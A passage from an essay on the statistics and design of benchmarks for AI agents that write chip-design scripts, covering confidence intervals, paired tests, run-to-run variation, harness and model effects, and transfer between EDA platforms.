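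Publishing the full record of every run is the most useful remedy, because it lets others find errors that the developers missed. After rescoring the old runs, Gurram withdrew several claims from earlier versions of the paper. For the open models, the validator could check only the final answers, because nothing else had survived. On 1,040 runs with full records, checking only the final answers accepted 49.4%, while the complete check accepted 41.5%. Where licences prevent publication, the developers of a chip-design benchmark could still have outside engineers review a random sample and publish the number of false passes and false failures for each model.

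## How many tasks and runs are needed to tell two systems apart?

On a benchmark with 50 tasks, such as ChatEDA-Bench, each task is worth two percentage points. A system that solves 31 of them scores 62%, but it might have solved 28 or 35 of another 50 tasks of the same kind. A 95% confidence interval is a range around the score that accounts for this variation. If many people repeated the test with fresh tasks and each computed an interval, about 95% of the intervals would contain the system's true accuracy, meaning its success rate on an endless supply of such tasks.

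The textbook interval for a score p from n tasks is p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n). It works poorly on small benchmarks. For 47 tasks out of 50 it runs from 87% to 101%, and for 50 out of 50 it has no width at all, as if one perfect run proved that the system never fails. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show both faults in real results from a tool-use benchmark with 20 tasks. In their simulations with 100 tasks, the supposed 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. One of the replacements they recommend is the Wilson interval:

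[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

For p = 0.62 and n = 50, this is (0.658 ± 0.140) / 1.077, or 48% to 74%. The same calculation for three other scores gives:

| Tasks solved, of 50 | Score | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | 62% | 48% to 74% |
| 41 | 82% | 69% to 90% |
| 47 | 94% | 84% to 98% |
| 50 | 100% | 93% to 100% |

Wu and colleagues list all four ChatEDA-Bench scores without intervals and don't mention repeated runs. The lower two scores come from an earlier paper. Even intervals calculated with the formula are probably too narrow, because it assumes that the tasks are a random sample of everything engineers might ask, and benchmark developers don't choose tasks that way.

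### Comparing systems task by task

When two systems are tested on the same tasks, an unusually hard set lowers both scores. Comparing their separate confidence intervals ignores this shared effect, whereas a paired comparison accounts for it by using only the tasks on which one system succeeds and the other fails.

The exact McNemar test treats each task on which the two systems differ as a coin toss. The p-value is the chance that two equally good systems would split these tasks at least as unevenly as observed. If one system wins all m of them, the two-sided p-value is 2 × (1/2)^m. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this calculation the sign test and shows that it agrees closely with the bootstrap, which redraws the tasks at random many times.

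If one system has a perfect score, the two differ only on the tasks the other fails. On a 50-task benchmark, a system that scores 94% fails three tasks, so p = 0.25, and a split like that is quite likely between equally good systems. A system that scores 82% fails nine, so p is about 0.004. At the usual threshold of 0.05, the test can distinguish a system from a perfect one only if it fails at least six tasks (p = 0.03), which means a score of 88% or less.

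When neither system is perfect, we need the results for each task, not just the two scores, to tell them apart. The step from 62% to 82% is a net gain of ten tasks. If the better system solved everything the weaker one did, the tasks that only one system solved split 10 to 0, and p = 0.002. If their successes overlapped as little as possible, the split is 19 to 9 and p = 0.09. Sometimes, though, the totals alone rule out a clear result. The iScript model solved 22 of 116 tasks at the first attempt and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 17, so even the most favourable split, 5 to 0, gives p = 0.06.

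Scores for individual task categories are even less precise. ChatEDA-Bench has 15 simple flow calls, and a system that solves 12 of them has an interval from 55% to 93%. Even if it solves all 15, the interval starts at 80%. A system that solves 10 is 33 points behind one that solves all 15, but the test gives p = 0.06 for that difference. Readers can use scores from categories this small to decide where to look for a weakness, but can seldom use them to confirm one.

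A perfect score also hides any further progress. A system that fails on 2% of requests will get 50 out of 50 about 36% of the time, and one that fails on 5% will do so about 8% of the time. If developers halve the failure rate of a system that scored 50 out of 50, the new version can at best tie with the old one. Raising the lower end of the Wilson interval to 99% would take about 380 tasks without a failure. Adding harder tasks is usually better than adding hundreds that every system solves.

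### Tasks, runs and designs

A score can change because the tasks differ, because the agent acts differently on the same task, or because the circuit or software differs. Measuring each of these effects requires a different kind of repetition.

To measure the variation between runs, *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested 12 combinations of model, agent program and randomness setting ten times each on the 500 software repairs in SWE-bench Verified. Each combination's best and worst scores were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart. Switching the randomness off did not reduce the variation much, because small numerical differences in the hardware and software that run a model can still change a word. In one pair of runs, the model's text was identical for 93 tokens before one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched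 a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and solved the task.

The typical standard deviation between runs was 1.5 points. On 50 tasks with a similar mix of difficulty, it would be about 4.7 points, because scores vary more when there are fewer tasks. Scores on a single task can vary much more. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of office software, the same model scored 0.80 on an expense claim in one run and 0.10 in another.

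Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a two-point improvement on the same 500 tasks takes about nine runs of each agent, and detecting a one-point improvement takes 36. That is enough to tell which agent does better on those tasks, but even a hundred runs would not show how either agent does on other tasks.

The choice of designs is easy to overlook because a benchmark can have many tasks but few circuits. If 50 requests all concern the aes circuit, an interval computed from them does not cover other circuits, such as a processor with large memory blocks. In Li and colleagues' complete flows, nine of ten designs met their timing targets, so the interval for the agent's success rate on new designs runs from 60% to 98%. Repeating each flow would not increase the sample beyond ten designs. The same limit applies to tools, since a benchmark often includes only one.

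*Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) illustrates both problems. The researchers gave agents a single task, improving a program that predicts flight delays, and ran six pairings of agent and model 52 times each. Comparing three runs of one pairing with three of another would have favoured the weaker pairing 28% to 44% of the time. When they tested the improved programs on flights from the following year, the programs kept only a third of their gain over the starting program. More runs on the original data would have given a more precise estimate of the gain but would not have revealed this drop. A script that an agent tunes on one circuit may similarly lose its advantage on the next.

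### Why five runs of a task are not five tasks

Liu and colleagues at Changxin report that their full agent scored 76.5% on EDA-Scripting-Bench, with a Wilson interval of 74.7% to 78.2%, using n = 2,245 (five runs of 449 tasks). The interval treats all 2,245 results as independent. But an agent that doesn't know a command will probably fail the same task five times, and the last four failures add little information.

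With n tasks and K runs of each, the variance of the average score is

σ_b²/n + σ_w²/(nK),

where σ_b² is the variance between tasks in the agent's success rate and σ_w² is the variance between runs of the same task. More runs reduce only the second term. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, therefore warns against pooling repeated answers and recommends averaging the runs of each task first, then computing the standard error from the averages. *SpatialBench* (2025), a biology benchmark with three runs per task, follows this method.

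The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variance that lies between tasks, σ_b²/(σ_b² + σ_w²). A repeat is as informative as a new task when the ICC is 0 and adds no information when it is 1. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) measured values from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, a benchmark of general tool-using tasks. The paper's formula for the standard error pools the repeats, treating every run as independent, although the paper later warns against this. With K runs per task, the correct interval is wider than the pooled one by a factor of √(1 + (K − 1) × ICC), which is between 1.5 and 2.0 for five runs and the GAIA values.

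The Changxin results allow an estimate of how much of the variance on EDA-Scripting-Bench lies between tasks. If every task had the same 76.5% chance of success, the scores of whole runs would have a standard deviation of 2.0 points. The observed standard deviation is 1.0 points, which corresponds to a quarter of the variance, so about three quarters probably lies between tasks. Including that share widens the interval to about 73% to 80%, twice the width of the published one. The estimate is rough because five runs are too few to measure a standard deviation well.

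The tasks are also not fully independent, because the 157 matched Virtuoso tasks reuse PyAether specifications, leaving only 292 separate specifications. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025), which derives 600 requests from 60 originals, uses a clustered standard error to account for related items having similar results. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times the simple one.

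### Would a better analysis only tighten the intervals?

In a footnote, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their intervals for the difference between two versions of the agent treat the versions as independent and pool the task-runs. They add that a paired analysis, clustered by task, "would only tighten them". Pairing does tighten an interval when the versions tend to succeed on the same tasks, but clustering widens it. For two versions with the same σ_b² and σ_w², the variances of the difference are:

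- pooled and independent: 2(σ_b² + σ_w²)/(nK)
- paired and clustered by task: 2σ_b²(1 − r)/n + 2σ_w²/(nK)

Here r is the correlation between the two versions' success rates across tasks. The second expression is smaller only if r is greater than 1 − 1/K, which is 0.8 for five runs. The remark is therefore true only for very similar versions.

The smallest of the group's main effects shows the difference this makes. An agent that learned only whether its trial code had passed or failed scored 3.1 points higher than one that learned nothing. If half of the variance lies between tasks, the interval for this gain depends on r as follows:

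| Correlation between versions | 95% interval for the 3.1-point gain |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 to 5.4 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 to 5.8 (as published) |
| 0.5 | −0.4 to 6.6 |

Wang's results make high correlations plausible, since models of similar overall accuracy tend to succeed on the same questions. But removing an agent's tools may change which tasks it can solve, and the paper doesn't report the results by task needed to calculate r. Even if repeated runs added no information and the versions' results were uncorrelated, the intervals would be only 2.2 times as wide, and the larger gains, from document search (10.3 points) and running code (7.9 points), would still be clearly above zero.

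Scores can also rise or fall together across a whole run. The version without document search had a standard deviation of 4.2 points between runs, but independent tasks should produce at most about 2.2. Chance alone would give such a wide spread less than 1% of the time, although this is the largest of a dozen such figures in the paper. Something, perhaps a slow server, may have affected many tasks in the same run. Based only on the scores of the five runs, the gain from document search is uncertain by about 5 points in either direction, compared with 2.6 in the published interval. Clustering by task would not correct this, because it does not account for a cause shared by different tasks in the same run.

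### Tasks needed to detect five or ten points

Miller gives a formula for planning a paired comparison. With one run per task, the number of tasks is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / d².

d is the difference to detect between the two systems, and V is the variance of the difference in their results on a single task. When d is small, V is roughly the share of tasks on which only one system succeeds. The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of finding a difference between equally good systems, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size d.

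V has to come from earlier results or a rule of thumb. Wang compared many pairs of models on many benchmarks and found that V is usually close to p(1 − p), where p is the accuracy. For systems that solve about 80% of tasks, V = 0.16. Detecting five points then takes 7.85 × 0.16 / 0.0025 ≈ 503 tasks, and detecting ten points takes a quarter of that:

| Design of the comparison, accuracy about 80% | Five points | Ten points |
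|---|---|---|
| Different tasks for each system, one run | 1,005 | 252 |
| Same tasks, one run | 503 | 126 |
| Same tasks, five runs of each | 302 | 76 |

The last row assumes that half of V comes from variation between runs. Averaging five runs cuts that half to a fifth of its size. The assumption is cautious because Wang found that run-to-run variation usually accounts for more than half in paired comparisons. All the figures assume unrelated tasks and an evaluator that makes no mistakes. An evaluator that shrinks every gap by 15%, as in the earlier example, raises the number of tasks needed by about 40%. That number also depends on the systems' accuracy. At 50% accuracy, a paired comparison with one run per task needs 785 tasks to detect a five-point gap and 197 to detect a ten-point gap.

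In an example, Miller calculates that detecting a three-point difference takes 969 tasks, and therefore advises that new benchmarks have at least 1,000. The calculation mistakenly uses a variance of 1/9, when the example's assumptions give 1/12. The correct answer is 727 tasks, which is still far more than any of the chip-design benchmarks has.

The formula also gives the smallest difference that a benchmark can reliably detect. At 80% accuracy and with one run, that is about 16 points for 50 tasks and 5 points for 449. Repeated runs can partly make up for having fewer tasks. Five runs of 302 tasks can replace one run of 503, which saves writing 201 tasks but triples the computing time. At the 550 seconds per task that the Changxin agent needed, the time rises from about 77 hours to about 231 for each system.

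## How much of a score is due to the model?

On ChatEDA-Bench, EDAid with ChipLlama-70B solved all 50 tasks and ChatEDA with GPT-4 solved 31. The gap is far too large to be due to chance, but the scores reflect the harnesses as well as the models. GPT-4 worked alone from the wrapper's documentation, without worked examples, while ChipLlama had worked examples, three attempts and a judge.

Wu and colleagues also tested most of the combinations in between:

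| Harness | GPT-4 | ChipLlama-70B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, no worked examples | 62% | 90% |
| One agent, worked examples | 82% | 94% |
| Three agents and a judge, worked examples | not tested | 100% |

The worked examples raised GPT-4's score by 20 points but ChipLlama-70B's by only 4. ChipLlama had probably already learned most of what the examples show from its training on chip-design scripts, whereas GPT-4 had to get it from the prompt. The examples doubled GPT-3.5's score from 28% to 56%, close to GPT-4's score without them.

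This means there is no single correct way to divide the 38 points between model and harness. If we change the model first, the model accounts for 28 points, the examples for 4 and the extra agents for 6. If we add the examples first, they account for 20 points, the model for 12 and the extra agents for 6. Let S(m, h) be the score of model m in harness h. The interaction between model and harness is

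[S(m₂, h₂) − S(m₁, h₂)] − [S(m₂, h₁) − S(m₁, h₁)],

the lead of one model over the other in the second harness minus its lead in the first. Only if this is zero does the better model add the same number of points in both harnesses. For GPT-4 and ChipLlama-70B, with and without examples, it is 12 − 28 = −16 points.

The paper's best comparison of the two models is GPT-4's 82% with ChipLlama's 94%, since both had worked examples. The difference is six tasks, which gives p = 0.03 in a McNemar test if ChipLlama solved every task that GPT-4 solved, and more than 0.05 otherwise. Without examples, ChipLlama's lead is clear regardless of which tasks each model solved (p is at most 0.007). So ChipLlama is better at using the wrapper from documentation alone, but its lead is less certain once GPT-4 has a few examples.

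Wu and colleagues did not run GPT models in EDAid because the judge's choice depends on the model's probabilities. Only the judge needs these probabilities, however, so GPT-4 could have written the three scripts and ChipLlama could have judged them. EDAid's model also produces three scripts and three verdicts per task instead of one script, and GPT-4 might have scored higher with three attempts and a judge.

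Worked examples in an agent's prompt can also inflate its score if they come from the benchmark itself. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, tested nine models on nine general benchmarks and had to discard one agent program for τ-bench because its prompt contained examples from that benchmark. They discovered this only after paying for the runs.

### Documentation and feedback

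Liu and colleagues at Changxin varied the harness more systematically. They kept DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the model and switched its tools on and off. On the 449 tasks of EDA-Scripting-Bench, it scored:

| | Can't run code | Can run code |
|---|---|---|
| No documentation search | 19.7% | 66.2% |
| Documentation search | 68.6% | 76.5% |

Documentation search and the ability to run code each add almost 50 points on their own, but adding the second ability gains only 8 to 10 more. For example, documentation search adds 48.9 points for an agent that can't run code and 10.3 for one that can. The two overlap because an agent without documentation can get information from the software by running code. In the PyAether tasks, the agent used Python's own inspection commands in 87% of its attempts without documentation search, compared with 49% with it.

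The documentation also includes notes from earlier experiments, in which an agent tried commands and recorded behaviour the manual leaves out. Without these notes, the score falls from 76.5% to 72.9% and the agent takes longer. A harness described in a paper as "documentation plus execution" could be one with or without such notes.

What the agent learns from running its code matters as much as being able to run it. In three versions with the same documentation, the group changed only what a trial run returned:

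| The agent receives | Score | Time per task | Tool calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 68.8% | 274 s | 17 |
| Pass or fail | 71.9% | 682 s | 43 |
| Full output and error messages | 76.5% | 550 s | 26 |

An agent that ran its code without seeing any result scored no better than one that didn't run it (68.8% against 68.6%). An agent told only that its code had failed kept guessing at the reason, so it made the most tool calls and took the longest. Showing the agent error messages instead made it more accurate, with fewer tool calls and less time. Scores can therefore differ by almost five points between two harnesses that both offer "execution feedback".

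An agent allowed only a few trial runs of its code can score lower than one that cannot run code at all. On the 158 PyAether tasks, the agent scored 63.8% with one trial run per task, 69.1% with three, 77.7% with ten and 82.5% with no limit. It scored 71.1% when it could not run code. Liu and colleagues observe that tight limits left work unfinished, presumably because the agent had planned for more trials. The score without execution varied by a standard deviation of 4.6 points between runs, so chance may account for part of the difference. Even so, someone who compared no execution only with a limit of one trial would probably conclude that running code does not help.

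### Does the harness matter more than the model?

The same group then kept the full harness and changed the model:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 76.5% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 74.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 73.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 69.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 58.6% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 53.2% |

Scores vary by 23.3 points across models and by 56.8 points across harnesses, which range from no tools to all of them. Liu and colleagues conclude that developers have invested too little in what an agent can observe. They acknowledge that the two ranges measure different things, but they still stress in the abstract that the range across harnesses is larger.

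The comparison between the range across harnesses and the range across models depends almost entirely on the weakest and strongest of each that are included. An agent with no documentation and no access to the software has to write commands for commercial tools from memory, and few engineers would consider using one. If the weakest harness is instead one with documentation but no execution, the range across harnesses shrinks from 56.8 points to 7.9, a third of the range across models. The range across models falls to 7.4 points without the two weakest models, and it would have risen to more than 70 if the group had added a small model that solves almost nothing.

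DeepSeek-V4-Pro with documentation alone beat DeepSeek-V4-Flash with every tool by ten points, so an engineer with the cheaper setup should change the model before adding execution. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro with no tools scored far below all five other models with the full set. The experiment can't show whether those five would gain as much from each tool, because it varied the harness only for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A weaker model might make less use of an error message, or need it more.

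### Rankings that reverse

PostEDA-Bench has results for several models in more than one agent program. In ReAct, the model reasons, calls a tool, reads the result and repeats. In Proposer–Critic, one agent describes the next action and a second checks or revises it before anything runs. In the adapted ORFS-agent, the model chooses which settings to vary and over what range, and a statistical optimiser then chooses the values to try. The table shows success rates from Liu and colleagues at Minnesota:

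| Task and model | ReAct | Other agent program |
|---|---|---|
| *Synthetic design-rule repair* | | *Proposer–Critic* |
| GPT-5 | 84.5% | 60.5% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 51.5% | 66.5% |
| *Several design targets at once* | | *ORFS-agent* |
| Gemma 4 31B | 11.0% | 1.5% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 4.0% | 20.0% |

On the repair tasks, GPT-5 leads Qwen by 33 points with ReAct but trails it by 6 with Proposer–Critic, an interaction of −39 points. The 6-point difference may be due to chance, since there are only 40 tasks and the paper gives no confidence interval for it, but the loss of a 33-point lead is too large to dismiss as chance. Testing only with ReAct would therefore have made GPT-5 look much better than Qwen at this work, even though the two score about the same with Proposer–Critic.

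Liu and colleagues suggest that the critic catches malformed edits before they reach the layout. That would explain Qwen's gain but not GPT-5's loss. GPT-5 may have lost because the critic rejected or spoiled edits that would have worked, but the paper does not examine this.

For the tasks with several targets, they attribute the reversal to the models' choice of settings. Qwen picked useful settings for the optimiser to search, while Gemma picked poor ones that it searched just as thoroughly. But the agent programs also had very different budgets. ORFS-agent ran the design flow 18 times per task. A ReAct agent had 16 actions, but each file it read used up one of them, and Gemma averaged about two flow runs. Some of Qwen's improvement may come from having many more trials.

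Kapoor and colleagues found a similar pattern in web browsing. On Online Mind2Web, a benchmark of tasks on websites, Claude models did better with an agent program called BrowserUse, and OpenAI models with one called SeeAct. Such comparisons are rare. Before their study, only two of the nine benchmarks had results for four or more of their models in the same agent program. On its page for *Terminal-Bench*, a benchmark of command-line tasks, Epoch AI therefore attributes each score to a combination of model and agent program.

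### Limits on actions, time and memory

The newest version of the PostEDA-Bench paper adds Claude Opus 5, tested only in ReAct. With at most eight actions per run, Claude Opus 5 raised the best success rate on design-rule repair from 85.5% to 95.0% in the synthetic set and from 36.7% to 54.7% in the practical set. Gemma 4 31B, a much smaller open model, scored 82.0% on the synthetic set with the same limit and 95.0% with a limit of 16. On that set, doubling the limit therefore raised Gemma's score as much as switching to Claude Opus 5 would have.

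The action limit also matters on the other tasks. It is normally eight actions for repairs and 16 for design targets. The last column is for Reflexion, a method that gives the agent two fresh attempts, each with the normal limit, and adds the agent's written lessons from the first attempt to the prompt for the second.

| Gemma 4 31B | Half the limit | Normal limit | Double the limit | Reflexion |
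|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic repair | 59.5% | 82.0% | 95.0% | 91.0% |
| Practical repair | 22.7% | 28.0% | 43.3% | 44.7% |
| One design target | 25.1% | 64.6% | 74.9% | 74.9% |
| Several design targets | 1.0% | 11.0% | 28.0% | 21.0% |

Liu and colleagues compare Reflexion with the normal action limit and attribute the whole gain to its written lessons. But Reflexion uses up to twice as many actions, and a second attempt would solve some additional tasks even without lessons. Compared with one long attempt of the same total length, Reflexion is slightly better on practical repair, equal on single targets and worse on the other two. The experiment shows that more actions help, but not that the lessons do, because it didn't include a second attempt without lessons.

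A limit on actions can also suit one model's way of working better than another's. Claude Opus 5 met only 2.0% of the combined design targets, fewer than most of the weaker models. On the design-target tasks, it used an average of 14 actions per task to read files, which left room for only 1.3 flow runs. Gemma read about five files. Opening a file takes moments and a flow run typically takes about five minutes, but both count the same toward the limit. Claude might do much better if only flow runs counted, so its low score is weak evidence that it can't balance speed against power.

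The same model setting can raise scores on one task and lower them on another. Switching off Gemma's reasoning before each action lowered its success on synthetic repair from 82% to 51%, but raised it on combined targets from 11.0% to 18.5%. Kapoor and colleagues found that more reasoning did not improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. A harness that uses one reasoning setting for every model may therefore lower some models' scores. Adding a picture of the layout raised GPT-5's score on synthetic repair from 84.5% to 94.0%, but a model that can't read images gains nothing from it.

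Hardware also affects scores. PostEDA-Bench limits each flow run to 30 minutes. The slowest tenth of runs took at least 1,807 seconds, just over the limit, so about one run in ten seems to have timed out. The runs used a 128-core computer with five agents working at once. On a slower machine, more runs would hit the limit and the same model would probably score lower.

Anthropic measured how much resource limits affect scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0. It ran the same Claude model, harness and tasks under six resource settings, from a strict limit to no limit (gu-log, *Anthropic Exposes AI Benchmarks' Dirty Secret*, 2026). *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* reports a 6-point difference between the scores at the two extremes (p < 0.01). The strictest setting leaves no spare memory for a brief spike in use, so a run can fail however good the agent's work is. *Infrastructure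 configuration affects agentic coding evals as much as model capability*, a summary of the experiment, advises scepticism about any lead of less than three points unless the resource settings are public.

Terminal-Bench 4.0 first ran its tasks with far more time, memory and processing power than they needed, then set limits generous enough not to affect the scores. Chip-design benchmarks could do the same for most tasks, though generous limits could mean very long runs when a single check takes three hours.

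A change in test conditions can raise or lower scores without changing the ranking much. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re corrected faults in 28 of Terminal-Bench 2.0's 89 tasks. The scores of 19 agents rose by up to 12 points, but their order hardly changed (the rank correlation was 0.958, where 1 means the same order). The faults probably hurt most agents in similar ways. Changing the agent program is more likely to change the order, because a program can help one model and hurt another.

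### The same harness or the best one for each?

A benchmark can reasonably compare models by running them all in the same harness, or by running each in the harness that suits it best, with equal budgets.

A common harness is the right choice for a company that already has an agent program and wants to know which model to put in it. The six-model comparison at Changxin is an example. However, a harness may favour the model its developers used while building it, and the PostEDA-Bench results show that a ranking from one harness may be a poor guide to the ranking in another. Testing every model in two quite different harnesses would expose most cases of such favouritism. Exactly equal conditions may still be impossible. Liu and colleagues at Minnesota set randomness to zero for every model except Claude Opus 5, which does not accept that setting.

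Someone choosing a complete system needs the second kind of comparison, because a general-purpose harness can understate what a model can do. Kapoor and colleagues found that agent programs written for a particular benchmark beat their general one in 9 of 12 comparisons on reproducing scientific papers and in 11 of 12 on software repair. The general program was usually cheaper, so the comparison has to include cost.

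"Equal budgets" can mean equal actions, time or money, and the choice can decide the result of a comparison. One pass through PostEDA-Bench's 145 tasks in ReAct cost $235 for Claude Opus 5 and $51 for GPT-5, so GPT-5 could attempt every task four times for the same money. If a company has few licences for its design software, tool time may be scarcer than money. Running the tools took 83% to 93% of the time on the design-target tasks, so a cheaper model would save little time.

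Testing at a single budget also doesn't show how a system performs at other budgets. Kapoor and colleagues instead plot accuracy against cost. On Online Mind2Web, Claude Sonnet 4 in BrowserUse cost $1,577 and GPT-5 in SeeAct cost $171, but their accuracy differed by only two percentage points. Most users would choose the cheaper system even if it were the less accurate of the two.

If developers try three harnesses for each model on the test tasks and publish the best score, that score is partly due to luck. They should choose the harness on separate tasks and then run the test once with it. They should also spend similar effort on every system, which is hard to verify when one of the systems is their own.

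In *Benchmarking AI Agents for Hardware Design Automation via MCP Tool Calling*, Liparulo and Pierri (2026) tested only open models on local computers, because confidential component specifications could not leave the company. For users with this restriction, finding the best harness for a local model matters more than knowing how far the model trails the leading commercial systems.

EDAid's comparison of 62% with 100% fits neither design, because the model, the harness and the amount of computation all differ. It is evidence that the whole EDAid system beats GPT-4 with a plain prompt. The 82% and 94% figures are better to cite for a claim about the models. The same difficulty affects much of the field. In their survey of chip-design agents, Liu and colleagues conclude that the reported gains can't be reliably compared, because the systems differ in their models, tool budgets and design software.

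## Why may a result on one platform fail to hold on another?

A company that designs chips with Cadence Innovus may have only scores from OpenROAD to go by. It might hope that an agent will do about as well on Innovus, that the better of two models will still be the better one, or that a technique such as adding worked examples will help there too. These hopes can fail separately. If S(m, p) is the score of system m on platform p, then

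- the score carries over if S(m, p₁) and S(m, p₂) are about equal;
- the ranking carries over if S(m₁, p) − S(m₂, p) has the same sign on both platforms;
- the benefit of a method carries over if S(with, p) − S(without, p) is positive on both platforms, and ideally about as large.

Harder tasks lower every score, so a lower score on one platform is weak evidence about the platform itself unless the tasks on both platforms are equally hard. Task difficulty has less effect on rankings and on the measured benefit of a method, because the systems being compared face the same tasks on each platform. Both can still change when scores are near the maximum, since a method that adds 26 points to a score of 50% can add at most 10 points to a score of 90%.

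### OpenROAD and iEDA

The chip-design examples that Wu and colleagues used to train ChipLlama all concern OpenROAD, so iEDA-bench tests it on an unfamiliar platform. They trained each size of Llama 3 twice, once on these examples alone and once with the mathematics and programming examples added. With worked examples in the prompt, the four models scored:

| Model and training data | OpenROAD | iEDA |
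|---|---|---|
| 8B, chip design only | 78% | 50% |
| 8B, with mathematics and programming | 78% | 76% |
| 70B, chip design only | 88% | 74% |
| 70B, with mathematics and programming | 94% | 96% |

The extra data did not change the smaller model's score on OpenROAD, but it raised the model's score on iEDA by 26 points, or 13 tasks. The iEDA gain is significant (McNemar test, p < 0.05) regardless of how many tasks the model solved both with and without the extra data. A developer who tested the smaller model only on OpenROAD would have concluded that the extra data did not help.

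Wu and colleagues attribute the gain to a broader understanding of the whole design flow. But the mixed training set also had 188,000 examples instead of 8,000, so the amount of training may have mattered as much as its variety. They also give no scores for Llama 3 without any of this training, so it is unclear whether training on OpenROAD alone made the model worse at iEDA or failed to make it better.

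The ranking of models can change too:

| Model | OpenROAD, no examples | iEDA, no examples | OpenROAD, with examples | iEDA, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 28% | 30% | 56% | 50% |
| GPT-4 | 62% | 70% | 82% | 84% |
| ChipLlama-8B | 74% | 64% | 78% | 76% |
| ChipLlama-70B | 90% | 90% | 94% | 96% |

Without worked examples, ChipLlama-8B leads GPT-4 by 12 points on OpenROAD and trails it by 6 on iEDA. With examples, GPT-4 leads on both. Each platform has 50 tasks, so the 6-point gap on iEDA is three tasks and could easily be chance. Even the 18-point swing between platforms is statistically borderline, though its direction makes sense because ChipLlama's training covers OpenROAD and should help most there.

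The benefit of worked examples transfers better between platforms. They raised every model's score on both, and they helped ChipLlama-8B more on iEDA (12 points) than on OpenROAD (4 points), presumably because they supplied information missing from its training. Replacing a single agent with EDAid's three writers and a judge also raised scores on both platforms, by 10 and 8 points for the smaller model and by 6 and 4 for the larger.

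These scores can't establish which platform is harder to use, because there is no evidence that the two sets of tasks are equally hard. GPT-4, when given no examples, scored higher on the iEDA tasks than on the other set, while ChipLlama-8B scored lower.

### The same tasks in two layout tools

EDA-Scripting-Bench has a stronger design. Its 157 matched tasks ask for the same function in PyAether, the Python interface of Empyrean's Aether, and in SKILL, the scripting language of Cadence Virtuoso. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the model, Liu and colleagues at Changxin obtained these scores (the PyAether set has one additional task):

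| What the agent can use | PyAether | SKILL | PyAether's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14.3% | 33.2% | −18.9 |
| Documentation search | 71.1% | 52.2% | 18.9 |
| Running code | 73.4% | 45.2% | 28.2 |
| Both | 82.5% | 59.1% | 23.4 |

PyAether is harder than Virtuoso for a model that writes from memory, but easier for an agent with tools. Chance can't explain a swing of 42 points on this many tasks, so which platform is harder to script depends on the harness as well as on the programs themselves.

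Liu and colleagues don't explain why the model without tools does better in SKILL. The most likely reason is that the model has seen more SKILL code, since the language is decades old and its users have published a good deal of code.

The matched tasks share a specification but may differ in effort, even though they are described as holding difficulty fixed. Something that takes one command in Aether can take ten lines in Virtuoso. The direction of translation probably matters as well. Most of the tasks began as reference pages for individual PyAether commands, so Aether is sure to have a command that fits them, while Virtuoso may not. A set that started from SKILL's manual might show a smaller gap. Deriving half the tasks from each platform's documentation would remove this bias.

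The group also ran six models with the full harness on every platform. The Tcl tasks, for Innovus and a waveform viewer, are not matched to the others:

| Model | PyAether | SKILL | Tcl |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 82.5% | 59.1% | 89.9% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 86.8% | 57.2% | 80.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | 83.3% | 54.4% | 82.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 77.0% | 55.5% | 75.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.1% | 47.0% | 70.4% |
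| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 63.8% | 42.5% | 53.3% |

All six models scored lower in SKILL than in PyAether, so the gap with the full harness is not peculiar to one model. The same four models beat the other two on every platform, but the order within each group varied. DeepSeek-V4-Pro came first in SKILL and Tcl but third in PyAether, and the bottom two models changed places. Both DeepSeek models scored higher on the Tcl tasks than on the PyAether tasks, while the other four scored lower, so which of the two is harder depends on the model.

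### Error messages, inspection and time limits

Liu and colleagues traced much of SKILL's difficulty to how little information its error logs give the agent. Among logs that contain any text, 88.6% include a line number in PyAether, compared with 0.2% in SKILL. A typical SKILL log is a single line of 67 characters, compared with 262 characters in PyAether, and gives the function's name but not the place where it failed. Without that location, the agent tends to rewrite the whole script instead of repairing the faulty line.

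Virtuoso can report the file and line of an error, but only with a debugging option that is off by default. Even with the option on, this detail goes to a separate output stream that the harness does not pass to the agent. The poor error messages are therefore partly due to the harness, although Liu and colleagues treat them as a property of the toolchain. Switching on the option and forwarding that stream might produce a better SKILL score with the same model and software.

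Removing documentation search lowered the agent's score by 13.9 points in SKILL, 9.1 in PyAether and 7.7 in Tcl. Differences in what the agent could look up from within each platform help to explain this. In PyAether, it could partly make up for the loss by using Python's inspection commands. Tcl can also list its commands, and Innovus lets a script query the design. In the SKILL test environment, the corresponding functions failed, and the agent could check only whether a command with a given name existed.

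Letting the agent run code added 11.4 points in PyAether, 6.9 in SKILL and 5.3 in Tcl, a different pattern from documentation search. Both methods helped on all three, but by different amounts. A developer with time to build only one would do better to choose documentation search for Virtuoso and running code for Aether.

Timeouts account for another part of the gap. Attempts in SKILL that ran out of time had typically run code 23 times, compared with four times in attempts that passed. Liu and colleagues conclude that SKILL's deficit comes from this stage, before the agent hands in a script. Their own counts do not support that:

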